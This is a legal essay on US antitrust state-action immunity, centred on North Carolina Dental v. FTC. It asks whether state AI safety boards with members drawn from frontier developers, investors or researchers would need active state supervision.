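# North Carolina Dental and State AI Safety Boards with Industry Members

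## Antitrust law and the immunity of the states

Federal antitrust law in the United States protects competition between businesses, but state-action immunity exempts restraints on competition that are a state's own policy. Lawyers also call this exemption Parker immunity, after the 1943 case in which the US Supreme Court first recognized it. It matters for artificial intelligence because states that want to oversee AI need people who understand it, and many of those people work for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. In California, for instance, a bill called SB 813 proposed that the state designate private auditors to assess the risks of AI systems. The exemption may not apply when a state gives power over a market to people who earn their living in it. The Supreme Court denied it to North Carolina's dental board on those grounds in *North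 Carolina Bd. of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015).

### What the antitrust laws forbid

Congress passed the Sherman Act in 1890. Section 1 bans every "contract, combination in the form of trust or otherwise, or conspiracy" that restrains trade among the states or with foreign nations. The offense requires an agreement, so two rivals break section 1 if they agree to raise their prices, but a company that raises its prices on its own does not.

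Courts long ago narrowed the ban on restraints of trade to unreasonable ones, because every contract restrains the people who sign it and a literal reading would catch a great deal of ordinary business. The Federal Trade Commission's guide to the antitrust laws gives the example of two people who form a partnership, which may be lawful even though they stop competing with each other. Courts condemn plain agreements to fix prices, divide markets or rig bids as "per se" violations, without considering any justification. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing a restraint's harm to competition against its benefits to competition.

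Violating section 1 is a felony, punishable by fines of up to $100 million for a corporation and $1 million for an individual, and by up to ten years in prison. The FTC notes that prosecutors usually reserve criminal charges for intentional and clear violations such as price fixing. Civil suits are the more common risk. Under the Clayton Act of 1914, a private party harmed by an antitrust violation can sue for three times its losses and ask a court to stop the practice.

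Congress created the FTC in the same year. Section 5 of the FTC Act (*Unfair methods of competition unlawful; prevention by Commission*) bans "unfair methods of competition". The FTC doesn't technically enforce the Sherman Act, but every violation of that act also violates section 5, so the FTC can pursue the same conduct. Section 5 also covers somewhat more than the Sherman Act. In a passage that George Washington University's competition researchers quote, the Supreme Court read it to include practices that the Commission finds contrary to public policy for other reasons. Only the FTC can bring cases under section 5.

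### Why rivals who write rules together attract suspicion

Competitors can restrain trade without discussing prices. On a second page, about anticompetitive practices, the FTC warns about competitors who interact so much that they no longer act independently, and about competitors whose collaboration lets them wield market power together. Both can happen when competitors write the rules of their own market.

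In 1988 the U.S. Supreme Court, in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.*, called agreement on a product standard "implicitly an agreement not to manufacture, distribute, or purchase certain types of products", and added that members of private standard-setting associations often have economic incentives to restrain competition. Pitofsky quoted the passage in *Self Regulation and Antitrust* while he was chairman of the FTC, and warned that competitors may use self-regulation to disadvantage new rivals or new forms of competition.

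Many standards are useful, but they can be hard to identify because a rule that keeps out dangerous goods can look much the same on paper as one that keeps out cheap goods. The people who write a rule may profit from keeping out cheap goods, whatever they intended. Suppose the largest AI developers agreed on a safety test too expensive for any small company to run. The test might well catch dangerous models, but it would also reduce competition. A court would want to know which effect the developers wanted and whether a cheaper test would have worked.

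A private agreement of this kind depends on persuasion or commercial pressure, but if a state adopts the rule, sellers must obey it or face penalties. The Sherman Act applies to "persons", which Congress defined to include corporations and associations that exist under the laws of any state. The definition does not mention the states themselves.

### Raisins and the sovereign state

The Supreme Court interpreted that omission in a case about raisins. Almost all the raisins Americans ate came from one zone in California, where a state statute, the Agricultural Prorate Act, allowed a program to restrict how many reached the market. Under the program for the 1940 crop, a grower could sell only 30 percent of the standard raisins through ordinary channels. Half of the crop went into a "stabilization pool", from which a committee sold at no less than the prevailing price, and at least a fifth went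 into a surplus pool for by-products and similar uses. The price growers received rose from $45 a ton before the program took effect to $55 or more immediately afterward. Brown, a grower and packer with contracts to sell more than 762 tons of that crop, sued to stop state officials from enforcing the program. The federal government sided with Brown on the Sherman Act.

In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Brown. It assumed that the program would have violated the Sherman Act if private growers had organized it by agreement. But the justices found nothing in the Act's language or history to suggest that Congress wanted to restrain a state, or officers carrying out its legislature's orders. Because the states are sovereign in "a dual system of government," they reasoned, a court should not lightly assume that Congress meant to nullify a state's control over its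 own officers without saying so. The immunity therefore rests on an interpretation of the Sherman Act, and the Court assumed that Congress could have banned such programs. Because the reasoning depends on state sovereignty, the doctrine applies to states and not to federal agencies.

*Parker* is more relevant to AI boards than its subject suggests because of the growers' role in the program. Ten producers could petition for a program, a committee drafted it, and the growers voted on it. The Director of Agriculture picked the committee from the growers' own nominees and could add up to two packers. But before the growers voted, a state commission had to approve the draft. Its nine members were the Director and eight people whom the governor appointed and the state senate confirmed. The commission had to hold a public hearing and find that the program was reasonably calculated to meet the statute's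 aims, and it could change the program before approving it. On those facts, the Supreme Court concluded that the state had adopted the program and enforced it.

In the same opinion, the justices limited the immunity. A state cannot shield people from the Sherman Act merely by authorizing them to violate it or by declaring their conduct lawful. Much of the later litigation concerns whether a state has adopted a policy or merely authorized a violation.

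### The two-part test

During the 1970s the Court decided case by case which restraints were immune. It denied immunity to fee schedules that Virginia's state bar enforced against lawyers, because the state supreme court's ethical rules did not require them. It also denied immunity where a state agency had passively accepted an electric utility's tariff. It granted immunity to Arizona's ban on lawyer advertising, which the Arizona Supreme Court reexamined when it heard enforcement cases. The Court set out a general test in 1980, in a dispute about 27 cases of wine.

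California required wine producers to file price contracts or price schedules with the state, and a wholesaler that sold to retailers below the filed price risked a fine or the loss of its license. State officials charged Midcal Aluminum, a distributor in southern California, with selling those 27 cases below the E. & J. Gallo Winery's price schedule. Midcal admitted the charge and challenged the whole system in court. California had run a parallel scheme for spirits, and evidence from an earlier case suggests how such schemes affected customers. In July 1976, five leading brands of gin each sold in the state for exactly $4.89 a fifth.

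Drawing the earlier cases together, the U.S. Supreme Court, in *California Retail Liquor Dealers Assn. v. Midcal Aluminum, Inc* (1980), set two conditions for immunity:

1. Clear articulation: the restraint must be "clearly articulated and affirmatively expressed as state policy".
2. Active supervision: the state itself must actively supervise the policy. In later cases the Court has taken this to mean that the state reviews the substance of particular decisions and has the power to veto or change them.

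California easily met the first condition because its legislature had explicitly allowed producers to control resale prices. It failed the second because the state did not set prices, review whether the filed prices were reasonable, regulate the terms of the contracts, or monitor the market. It did punish wholesalers who departed from the prices producers had chosen. The justices wrote that a state could not defeat the national policy in favor of competition by casting "a gauzy cloak of state involvement" over private price-fixing.

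Immunity depends on whether the state itself decided to impose the restraint. A state may therefore abolish competition in a market altogether, but it may not leave prices to private sellers and then enforce them, a result that can look backward. The Court remarked in a footnote that a state like Virginia, which took complete control of liquor distribution, would be immune. Virginia had made the decision itself, so voters who disliked the price of whiskey knew whom to blame, whereas in California the decision was made by Gallo, a private wine producer.

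### The ladder of actors

How much of the test a body must pass depends on what sort of body it is. Nuechterlein, Shonka and colleagues, in *Brief for the Respondent*, the government's filing in the North Carolina case, summarized the law before the 2015 decision. It amounts to a ladder:

| Who restrains competition | Clear articulation | Active supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature, or state supreme court acting as a lawmaker | Not required | Not required |
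| Municipality | Required | Not required |
| State agency | Required | Probably not required, but undecided |
| Private party | Required | Required |

The immunity for a state's own sovereign acts can protect practitioners who regulate their own profession, provided that somebody above them makes the final decision. Edward Ronwin failed the Arizona bar examination in 1974 and later sued members of the committee that graded it. He alleged that the committee's seven members, all of whom belonged to the state bar, had set the passing mark to limit the number of new competitors. In *Hoover v. Ronwin* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court threw out the suit by four votes to three. The Arizona Supreme Court had appointed the committee, required it to file its grading formula in advance, and kept the final decision on every applicant. The majority wrote that the committee members, "conspire as they might",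 could not reduce the number of lawyers in Arizona.

Justice Stevens argued in dissent that the committee could not share the Arizona court's immunity, because nobody claimed the court had told it to limit the number of lawyers. The majority answered that even if the court agreed with its committee every time, the decision would still be the sovereign's. That reasoning is generous to advisory committees, but it may not help an AI board much, since such a board is more likely to answer to a governor or a department head than to a legislature or a supreme court. The justices expressly left open whether a governor counts as sovereign for this purpose.

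Cities are one level down. Eau Claire, Wisconsin, owned the only sewage treatment plant available to four neighboring towns. The city refused to treat the towns' sewage, but it would serve landowners in the towns if their areas voted to join the city and they also used its sewage collection service. The towns, which saw themselves as potential competitors in collecting sewage, sued under the Sherman Act. In *Town of Hallie v. City of Eau Claire* (1985), a unanimous Supreme Court ruled for the city and held that a municipality needs only clear articulation to be immune.

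The justices treated supervision as evidence that the body restraining competition is carrying out state policy. With a private party there is "a real danger that he is acting to further his own interests". A city poses little danger of private price-fixing. Its officers face elections, and in some states open-government laws expose their work to the public. A city might still favor its own residents over the rest of the state, but the Court thought clear articulation was enough to deal with that.

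The Court also applied the clear-articulation requirement leniently to Eau Claire. Wisconsin's statutes did not mention competition, but they let cities run sewage systems and decide which areas to serve, and the Court held that anticompetitive effects were a "foreseeable result" of that power. A neutral grant of authority is not enough, however. The Court had already refused to accept Colorado's general grant of home rule as a policy on cable television.

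In 2013 the justices tightened the standard in a case about a public hospital authority in Georgia, which had relied on its general power to acquire and lease property. States routinely give private corporations similar powers, according to Justia's summary of *Fed. Trade Comm'n v. Phoebe Putney Health Sys., Inc* (2013). It was not enough that a reasonable legislature could have anticipated their anticompetitive use. The opinion, as quoted by the law firm Mintz (2013), required the state to have "affirmatively contemplated the displacement of competition", and the displacement had to be the "inherent, logical, or ordinary result" of the authority the state granted. By that reasoning, a statute that only let an AI board hire staff, sign contracts and publish guidance would probably not cover a decision to shut a company out of the market. A statute that let the board license models, or refuse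 to, would be more likely to do so.

Private parties are at the bottom and must meet both parts of the test, no matter how clearly the legislature has stated its policy. This group includes the wine producers in *Midcal* and the trucking companies in a 1985 case that used rate bureaus to propose joint rates to state commissions. The Court cited the trucking case for this point in *Hallie*.

The remaining category is the state agency, which an AI board would most naturally claim to be. In a 1985 footnote in *Hallie*, the Supreme Court thought that a state agency, like a city, would probably not need active supervision, but it did not decide the issue. The Court added that regulation by a private party always requires supervision. The footnote does not settle whether supervision is required for an agency whose members are also private parties.

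A state AI board with industry members could easily resemble both a city and a private party. Like the city of Eau Claire, it would have the form of a public body, since a statute would create it and call it an agency, and its members might swear an oath and meet in public. But voters would not elect those members, and some could draw salaries from businesses that gain or lose by the board's decisions. That danger led the Court to require supervision of private parties. The question is whether such a board would also need supervision or would be exempt, as Eau Claire was.

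## What the Supreme Court decided in North Carolina Dental

In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015), a dispute about teeth whitening, a six-justice majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held that a state board needs active supervision if a controlling number of its decision-makers are active market participants. An active market participant is a member with a current private stake in the market the board regulates. A controlling number is enough such members to determine the board's decisions.

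### The board and the kiosks

North Carolina's Dental Practice Act made the board "the agency of the State for the regulation of the practice of dentistry." Six of its eight members were licensed dentists, who had to keep practicing while they served. Other dentists chose them in elections that the board ran. Hygienists elected a seventh member, and the governor appointed the eighth, whom the statute called a "consumer." The Act gave public officials no way to remove an elected member. Fees from dentists and hygienists paid for the board's work, according to the federal appeals court's ruling in the same case, the Fourth Circuit's *The North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* (2013).

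In other ways the board looked like any government body. Its members swore an oath, and state laws on administrative procedure, public records and open meetings applied to it. A Rules Review Commission appointed by the legislature had to approve any regulation it wrote. The board had broad power over licensed dentists but very little over anyone else. It had no authority to order a non-dentist to stop practicing, but it could sue to stop a person from practicing without a license, as "any resident citizen" could, or refer the matter to a district attorney.

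Dentists in North Carolina began whitening teeth with peroxide gels or strips in the 1990s. Eight of the ten people who served on the board during the period in dispute earned substantial fees from the treatment. By 2003 non-dentists were selling it for less in salons and mall kiosks, and dentists complained to the board. A few warned that customers might get hurt, but most objected to the low prices.

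The board opened an investigation and put one of its dentists in charge. The hygienist and the consumer member took no part. The board's chief operations officer said the board was "going forth to do battle" with the non-dentists. Starting in 2006, the board sent at least 47 cease-and-desist letters on official letterhead, to 29 providers by the Fourth Circuit's count. Many of the letters warned that practicing dentistry without a license is a crime, and stated or strongly implied that teeth whitening was dentistry. In 2007 the board persuaded the state's cosmetology board to warn cosmetologists against whitening, and it wrote to mall operators suggesting they consider expelling the whitening kiosks. As a result, non-dentists stopped offering the service in North Carolina, and companies that made or distributed their supplies left the state or delayed entering it.

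The Act did not make clear whether teeth whitening counted as dentistry, and dentists chose between two plausible readings. Under the Act, a person who "removes stains, accretions or deposits from the human teeth" is practicing dentistry, which might well cover a whitening kiosk. But Justice Anthony Kennedy, who wrote the majority opinion, considered the Act silent on whitening, which did not exist when the legislature passed the Act.

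### From the FTC to the Supreme Court

The FTC filed its complaint in June 2010, under section 5. The board asked the commissioners to dismiss it, arguing that a state agency was immune. They refused in February 2011, calling the board a "public/private hybrid." They reasoned that the answer depended on how confident a tribunal could be that the board decided independently of the people it regulated, and dentists had elected a decisive majority of the board's members. The board then sued in federal court to halt the proceeding, but a judge dismissed the suit.

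After a trial, an administrative law judge found that the board had unreasonably restrained trade, and in December 2011 the commissioners agreed. They ordered the board to stop telling non-dentists that they could not sell whitening. The board also had to write to everyone who had received a letter, explaining the proper limits of its authority and their right to ask a state court for a ruling.

The Fourth Circuit upheld the order in May 2013. All three judges agreed that a state agency is a private actor when market participants run it and other market participants elect them. They added that "more quintessential state agencies" could still argue that they needed no supervision. They also noted that private lawyers represented the board and that the state of North Carolina had never intervened on its behalf.

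Judge Barbara Milano Keenan joined the opinion but wrote separately to stress that the holding was narrow. It depended on the elections, she wrote, and the board would have had a much stronger claim to immunity if state officials had appointed its members. She also took the dentists' safety concerns more seriously than the FTC had. The board knew of customers with bleeding or chemically burned gums, kiosks without running water, and staff who worked without gloves or masks. Keenan wrote that North Carolina could decide those dangers justified a ban, but that the state itself had to make that decision. On this view, a board can be right about a danger and still have no immunity, and the same would be true of an AI safety board.

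No judge of the Fourth Circuit asked for a vote on rehearing the case before the full court, according to an order the FTC has published. The Supreme Court agreed to hear the case in March 2014. By then the board no longer contested the finding that it had acted anticompetitively, as Nuechterlein and colleagues noted in the government's brief, so only immunity remained in dispute. In its *Reply Brief for Petitioner* (2014), the North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners opened by arguing that public officials need not be "disinterested" to claim immunity for their regulatory acts. Justice Kennedy rejected that position in the Court's opinion of February 25, 2015, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Ginsburg, Breyer, Sotomayor and Kagan. Justice Alito dissented, joined by Justices Scalia and Thomas.

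### Kennedy's argument

Kennedy began from *Parker*'s principle that immunity exists out of respect for the states as sovereigns. It therefore covers only conduct that is an exercise of a state's sovereign power, and an agency's conduct does not qualify merely because the agency belongs to the government. A state that hands control of a market to a subordinate body must accept "political accountability" for the restraints it permits.

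Kennedy's second premise was that a practicing dentist who regulates dentistry has two loyalties and may not notice when they conflict, because professional standards "may blend with private anticompetitive motives." A dentist could sincerely believe that kiosks are dangerous, and believe it more readily because kiosks are cheap. Kennedy called this a "structural risk" and wrote that it implied nothing about any officer's good faith. A court can therefore require supervision without finding that any dentist was corrupt.

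A clear statute rarely removes the risk by itself, because a legislature can state a policy plainly and still leave open how far it goes. North Carolina had banned unlicensed dentistry without settling whether the ban covered teeth whitening. A lot of money may depend on such a question, and a body with a private interest may answer it in its own favor. Kennedy treated active supervision as the remedy because it requires the state to review and approve the policies the body uses to fill these gaps.

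The board's main argument was that it was a state agency and so exempt from the supervision requirement. Kennedy answered that the need for supervision depends on the risk of self-dealing, whatever the state calls the body. In 1975 the Court had denied Virginia's state bar immunity for its fee schedules, even though the bar was a state agency. Cities such as Eau Claire did not need supervision because voters can remove their officers, they govern many fields rather than a single trade, and they have no private stake in prices, none of which was true of the dental board.

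The 1985 footnote suggesting that state agencies probably needed no supervision had seemed to favor the board. Kennedy limited it to ordinary agencies and excluded "specialized boards dominated by active market participants." He thought such boards, even with an oath, open meetings and an official title, were more like private trade associations to which a state has given regulatory power.

Kennedy also drew support from *Columbia v. Omni Outdoor Advertising* (1991), although that case had favored immunity. A newcomer to the billboard business had accused a South Carolina city of conspiring with an established local company to restrict new billboards. The Court refused to strip the city of immunity on that ground, reasoning that nearly all regulation helps some people and hurts others, and that judges should not probe officials' motives. A body that has immunity therefore keeps it, however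 bad its reasons. Kennedy concluded that this made it more important for courts to be careful about who gets immunity in the first place, and that they should decide by looking at a body's structure and incentives.

The Court therefore held that the supervision requirement applies to a state board if "a controlling number of decisionmakers are active market participants in the occupation" it regulates. This holding divides what had been a single category of state agencies into two, and treats boards controlled by market participants like private parties.

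### Why the board lost on supervision

The board did not claim before the U.S. Supreme Court that anyone had supervised its campaign. It had made that argument in the Fourth Circuit, citing its reporting duties and various good-government laws, but that court agreed with the FTC that this "generic oversight" did not substitute for review of the particular acts in dispute.

The board could easily have involved the state by submitting a regulation defining whitening as dentistry to the Rules Review Commission, or by suing a kiosk in court. Instead, it sent letters that went only to their recipients. Kennedy observed that state officials may not even have known that the board had decided whitening was dentistry. He found no evidence that the state had started the campaign or agreed to it.

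The Court had no review to examine, so it had little reason to explain how much review is enough. Kennedy listed a few fixed requirements: the supervisor must look at the substance of a decision, be able to veto or change it, actually make a decision, and not be an active market participant. Beyond those, whether supervision is adequate depends on the circumstances, though a state does not have to micromanage.

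The Court left several other issues open. It assumed, as both sides did, that North Carolina had clearly articulated a policy of displacing competition. It did not decide whether the board had exceeded its powers under state law. It also left open whether board members can ever be immune from paying damages, because the FTC had not asked for money. Kennedy noted only that a state may pay for board members' defense and cover their losses.

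The decision also leaves open whether ordinary agencies must meet the supervision requirement. SCOTUSblog's *Opinion analysis* pointed out that boards that involve no market participants may not have to. A state AI office with a salaried staff and no industry members would probably rely on the 1985 footnote, which Kennedy narrowed but did not reject.

### Alito's dissent and the majority's answers

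Alito argued that *Parker* exempts state agencies, the dental board was a state agency, "and that is the end of the matter." The legislature had created the board, specified its membership and defined the practice it regulated. It had also required the board to file annual reports or face automatic suspension. He thought the two-part test was for deciding when private conduct should count as the state's, so it did not apply to a state agency.

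Alito supported this with history. When Congress passed the Sherman Act in 1890, lawyers understood the states to have exclusive power over their internal affairs, so the Act posed no threat to state licensing. The Act's reach grew later, as the Supreme Court expanded Congress's power over commerce, and it might have covered licensing laws if *Parker* had not prevented it. Medical and dental boards already existed in 1890, and practitioners often sat on them. Alito therefore saw a board of dentists as exactly the kind of regulation that *Parker* was supposed to protect.

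Kennedy answered that the states keep that power, provided they take responsibility for how their boards use it. North Carolina could have banned whitening kiosks by statute, or let its dentists propose a ban and then reviewed the proposal. But it could not let active market participants decide the matter unsupervised and still claim immunity for the result.

Alito's account of the raisin program was more awkward for the majority. California's growers had helped start and draft the program, and it could take effect only if 65 percent of producers, representing at least 51 percent of the acreage, approved it. Alito argued that the 1943 case would have come out differently if the Court had asked whether private interests had captured the program.

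Kennedy did not respond to this directly, but the facts of *Parker* suggest a reply. The growers could block a program but could not impose one by themselves, because a state commission had to approve the draft first, whereas North Carolina's dentists imposed a ban by themselves. *Parker* therefore fits the 2015 rule better than Alito allowed, even though the Court in 1943 had not yet made supervision a formal requirement.

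Alito also found it puzzling that a full state agency should get worse treatment than a city, since states are sovereign and cities are not. The majority replied that cities had earned their exemption through elections, broad responsibilities and a lack of private incentives. That reply is good if the purpose of supervision is to control incentives, but poor if immunity depends on a body's place in the government. Much of the disagreement between the two opinions is over which of these views is right, and *Omni* could not settle it. Alito read that case as a refusal to turn the Sherman Act into a good-government statute, which he accused the majority of doing by other means. Kennedy thought there was a difference between checking a board's structure beforehand and questioning its motives afterward.

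The two justices were closer on expertise. Alito observed that a dental board of certified public accountants would have less reason to favor dentists but would know little about dentistry. Kennedy accepted that a state may see substantial benefits in staffing its agencies with "experts in complex and technical subjects," and he praised the tradition of professional self-regulation at some length. He agreed that it would be concerning if the ruling discouraged good people from serving, but thought a state could avoid this by keeping its experts and supervising them. He also repeated what the Court had told doctors in a 1988 case about peer review, that the argument that antitrust law is bad for a profession belongs in the legislature.

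The majority opinion responds least to Alito's complaint about vagueness. He asked whether a "controlling number" meant a majority, and if so, why Kennedy had avoided the word. He also asked whether the test covered a minority that could obstruct the other members, or a chair who could veto regulations. He wondered whether a dentist who stopped practicing for a single term was still an active market participant, and whether it would matter if most members were orthodontists who did not whiten teeth. Kennedy answered none of these questions. Alito supposed that the lower courts and the FTC would work out the answers, but states had to design their boards in the meantime.

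Alito also had a more basic objection, which was that the test looked only at who sits on the board. An industry can capture its regulator in many other ways, and he noted in a footnote that critics had accused the FTC itself of being captured. He called the majority's rule a "rather crude test for capture." It is crude, but a court can establish where a member works far more easily than it can measure influence. The crudeness could matter a good deal for AI, because a board of independent academics who relied on frontier developers for research money and technical information might have no active market participants. If a court counted only current participants in the market, the board could avoid the supervision requirement and still do what the developers wanted.

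### Beyond licensed occupations

Kennedy's holding refers to "the occupation the board regulates." An AI safety board would regulate companies and the models they train, and nobody needs a license to work as a machine-learning engineer. A state could therefore argue that the 2015 rule covers only occupational licensing, not its AI board. The wording of the holding supports that argument, and Alito also described the decision's likely consequences in terms of the states' regulation of professions.

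Two other passages in the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion are broader, because they are not limited to occupations. Shortly before the holding, Kennedy wrote that active supervision is essential for "any nonsovereign entity—public or private—controlled by active market participants." He ended by writing that the Sherman Act does not let states "abandon markets to the unsupervised control of active market participants." The simplest explanation for the narrower word "occupation" is that the board before the Court regulated one.

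The precedents also support the broader reading. The two-part test comes from *Midcal*, a case about wine businesses, and Kennedy quoted *Allied Tube*, which was about product standards. It would be odd for the Court to draw a rule from cases about companies and apply it only to professionals.

In *Asheville Tobacco Board of Trade v. FTC* (1959), the Fourth Circuit considered a local board with power under North Carolina law to make rules for selling leaf tobacco at auction. The board was formally a state administrative agency, but its members were in the tobacco business and its officers came from among them. The court held that the board needed adequate state supervision because it existed "primarily for the benefit of those engaged in the business." When the Fourth Circuit ruled against the dentists in 2013, it relied on this case and saw no need to distinguish a trade from a profession.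 That makes *Asheville Tobacco* persuasive for AI boards, though it predates the modern test and does not bind courts in other circuits.

In 1998, however, the Eleventh Circuit excused a Florida association that underwrote property insurance from showing active supervision. According to the Fourth Circuit, the judges had found the association more like a municipality than a private actor. So a body in a commercial market may escape the requirement if it is public enough. But a court facing the same facts today would first have to ask whether insurers controlled the association, so the Florida case now offers such bodies less protection than it did.

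Early commentators did not read the decision as limited to licensing. *Statement by FTC Chairwoman Edith Ramirez on U.S. Supreme Court Ruling* described it as a limit on giving "private market participants" unsupervised authority to suppress competition. The Heritage Foundation's *North Carolina Dental Board and the Reform of State-Sponsored Protectionism* described boards controlled by participants in "the industry being regulated." Neither description is law, but Ramirez led the agency that had brought the case, and her wording would apply to a board of software companies as well as a board of dentists.

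Kennedy's reasons apply to companies at least as well as they apply to dentists. Courts have sometimes judged the professions more leniently than ordinary businesses because professionals have duties to the public. If dentists need supervision despite their code of ethics, it is hard to see why employees of a technology company would not. AI developers may also have a stronger incentive to exclude competitors. A dentist on the North Carolina board had to share the gains from expelling the kiosks with every other dentist in the state who whitened teeth. There are only a few frontier developers, so a rule that kept out one new rival could be worth a great deal to each of them. An engineer on an AI board might support such a rule out of real concern about the rival's models but, by Kennedy's reasoning, might not be able to tell how much of that concern was commercial.

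All of this is inferred from cases about other markets, but a court would probably apply the rule to an AI board controlled by employees of the companies it regulates, if the board had real power to decide which companies may sell models and on what terms. A state could argue from the word "occupation" that the rule doesn't cover such a board, but the argument would be weak.

Keenan's point about elections might give a state a stronger argument. Other dentists elected the dentists on North Carolina's board, whereas a governor or legislature would probably appoint the members of an AI board and might be able to remove them. The Supreme Court mentioned the elections when it described the board but did not include them in its holding. Appointment gives voters somebody to blame for a bad choice of members, but it does not change who pays those members' salaries, and the structural risk Kennedy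 described comes from their private interests.

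## Which board members count as market participants, and when they control a board

Kennedy's 2015 holding depends on two terms he did not define, "active market participants" and "a controlling number." They were easy to apply to the dental board, where practicing dentists held six of the eight seats, but would be much harder to apply to an AI board with two engineers from frontier developers, a professor and a venture capitalist. On October 14, 2015, the FTC's staff offered definitions of both terms in guidance for state officials on which boards needed supervision.

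### The FTC staff's definitions

According to Mintz's *FTC Answers the Call for Guidance Regarding Antitrust Compliance* (2015), FTC staff count a board member as an active market participant if the member holds a license from the board or provides any service the board may regulate. The member doesn't need to gain anything from the rule in dispute. That answered Alito's question about orthodontists who do not whiten teeth. Because the North Carolina board licensed orthodontists and regulated their work, control by orthodontists would "nevertheless trigger the requirement for active state supervision," according to the guidance quoted in DrBicuspid's *FTC weighs in on dental boards after Supreme Court ruling*.

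The staff also answered Alito's question about suspended practice, saying that a professional who temporarily stops practicing to serve on the board is still an active market participant.

Unlike Judge Keenan, the staff did not treat the way a member reaches the board as decisive. Under the guidance, a dentist can be a market participant whether appointed by the governor or elected by other dentists. State appointment practices support the staff's view. *Choosing the Gatekeepers* (Slivinski 2022) found that dozens of states require the governor to choose members of some licensing boards from a list drawn up by the industry's professional association. The study's publisher, the Pacific Legal Foundation, was not neutral, since it had filed a brief against the dental board, but anyone can check the statutes. Choosing from such a list is not very different from letting the association hold an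 election. The same would be true if an AI statute required a governor to pick from the developers' nominees.

FTC staff judged control by who can determine a decision, even if they are a minority of the board. Market participants can control a decision "as a matter of law, procedure, or fact," as Mintz put it, including through a veto or tradition. The National Law Review (2015) described a seven-member board with three market participants, where any action needs five votes. The other four members cannot approve anything by themselves, so the board needs supervision. C&M Health Law's *FTC Staff to State Regulatory Boards* (2015) described a five-member board with two dentists, who may control it if every regulation needs approval from at least one of them or if the other three members generally defer to them.

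Staff guidance does not bind a court, but it shows how the agency that sued North Carolina's dental board would approach the next board. A state's lawyers therefore have reason to take it seriously.

The guidance also leaves unclear how to treat board members who have a financial interest in an occupation but don't practice it. The staff advised that a state can avoid all conflict with antitrust law by filling a board only with people who have "no financial interest" in the occupation it regulates. A dental board falls outside that advice if one of its members owns shares in a chain of dental clinics, even if that member is not a dentist. But the shareholder has no license and treats no patients, and so does not clearly meet the staff's definition of a participant either. Many plausible members of an AI board are in the same position.

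### How common practitioner control is

Allensworth (2017), in *Foxes at the Henhouse*, read the statutes of all fifty states to find out who sits on their occupational licensing boards. The law required a majority of current license holders on 1,515 of the 1,790 boards, or 85 percent. That count includes 276 boards that license several occupations and had a majority only when the different licensees were added together. Without those, the total was 1,239 boards, or 69 percent. Michigan and Tennessee required a majority of licensees on every board. California had the lowest share, with 16 boards out of 34.

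These counts are conservative. If a statute required "experience" in an occupation but did not clearly require a license, Allensworth did not count that member as a practitioner. Allensworth also did not count boards whose statutory minimum number of licensees was less than a majority, even if the state appointed more. Hawaii's real estate commission, for example, had to include at least four brokers among its nine members but had seven.

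Allensworth's survey left out licenses for businesses, such as restaurants, so it would not have included a board that regulated AI companies. It is still useful evidence that states regulating a technical field usually give most of a board's seats to people who work in that field. About 78 percent of the boards could also make rules. A legislature that followed its usual practice for an AI board would probably create one that needed supervision.

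### From licenses to incentives

Allensworth interpreted "active market participants" as the people who stand to benefit from relaxed competition. For a licensing board, that means anyone who currently holds one of the board's own licenses. Because this rule is fixed, a state can apply it in advance, without investigating each member's business affairs.

An AI board would probably not license individuals, so a court could not check who held a license. It would have to use the staff's test of who provides a regulated service, or ask who gains when competition weakens, which is the concern behind Allensworth's rule. The second approach fits the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion better because Kennedy was concerned with incentives. The main question for each possible member is therefore whether that person would gain privately if the board's rules reduced competition among AI developers. The answers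 below are inferred from cases about other markets.

### Employees, former employees and investors

An employee of a frontier developer is the easiest case and almost certainly counts as a market participant. The state could argue that the company, not the engineer, provides the regulated service, and that the engineer's salary might stay the same if the board shut out a rival. But a company can act only through people, and this argument would also excuse any board of company representatives, including the tobacco dealers' board that the Fourth Circuit refused to excuse in 1959. Taking unpaid leave would not change this much, because an engineer who plans to return to the company is in the same position as a dentist who suspends practice for a term.

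It is less clear whether former employees count as market participants. Harris and Lee (2015), California's attorney general and a deputy, advised a state senator that the Court had left open whether a retired professional still participates in the market. The justices discussed the question at oral argument but did not resolve it. Allensworth would exclude retired professionals, though "barely," because they have permanently given up their financial interest in weaker competition. On that reasoning, a former employee who has sold every share in the company does not count, even if the person still feels loyal to it.

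A former employee who keeps the shares still has that interest. If the board kept out a rival and the company became more valuable, the former employee would profit, possibly by more than a current employee who lives on a salary. There are two arguments against counting this person: someone who merely holds shares is not "active" in the market, and the staff's definition requires a license or a service. Both are reasonable arguments about wording, but the reason for excusing retired dentists does not apply to a person with a large unsold stake, so the case for counting that person is somewhat stronger.

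Investors who never worked for a developer have the same incentive, and whether they count as participants should depend on the size of their stake and what they do with it. A venture capitalist who sits on a developer's board of directors helps run the company and almost certainly counts, while a teacher whose pension fund owns a tiny share of every large technology company almost certainly doesn't. Allensworth made a similar point about patients. Nearly everybody uses doctors and dentists, so if consumers counted as participants, participants would control every medical and dental board, and no state could avoid supervision by changing a board's membership. Counting everyone with a pension like the teacher's would have much the same effect on an AI board.

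Investors with large stakes and no role in management should be treated like former employees with unsold shares, because having once worked at a company adds nothing to the incentive that the shares create. An investor with shares in several competing developers would not be neutral either. They might not care which of those developers won, but they would still gain from a rule that kept newcomers out.

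### Professors, evaluators and customers

Suppose a professor runs a laboratory on a research grant from a frontier developer. The grant may pay for students and computing time, and the professor's hope of renewing it could easily affect a vote. But the university pays the professor's salary, the professor sells no models, and excluding a rival developer would not obviously bring the laboratory more money. It might bring in less, since the professor would have one fewer company to ask for grants.

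A court could count the professor as a market participant only by treating influence as participation, which the law has not done. Allensworth recounts that a 1980s proposal would have made immunity depend on whether an industry had captured its regulator, but the Court never adopted it. Under existing authority, the professor is not a participant. The professor would probably be one if the same company paid them in shares for consulting, or if they had founded an AI company.

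A nonprofit that charges developers to test models for safety raises a different problem, because it sells a service. Whether its director counts as a market participant depends on what the board can regulate. If the board regulates only developers, the director resembles a doctor on a board of chiropractors. Allensworth would not count the doctor, because the doctor is licensed by another board, may well have interests opposed to the chiropractors', and cannot trade votes with them on rules for medicine. The evaluator depends on developers' fees and is friendlier with them than many doctors are with chiropractors, but this is again an argument about influence rather than market participation.

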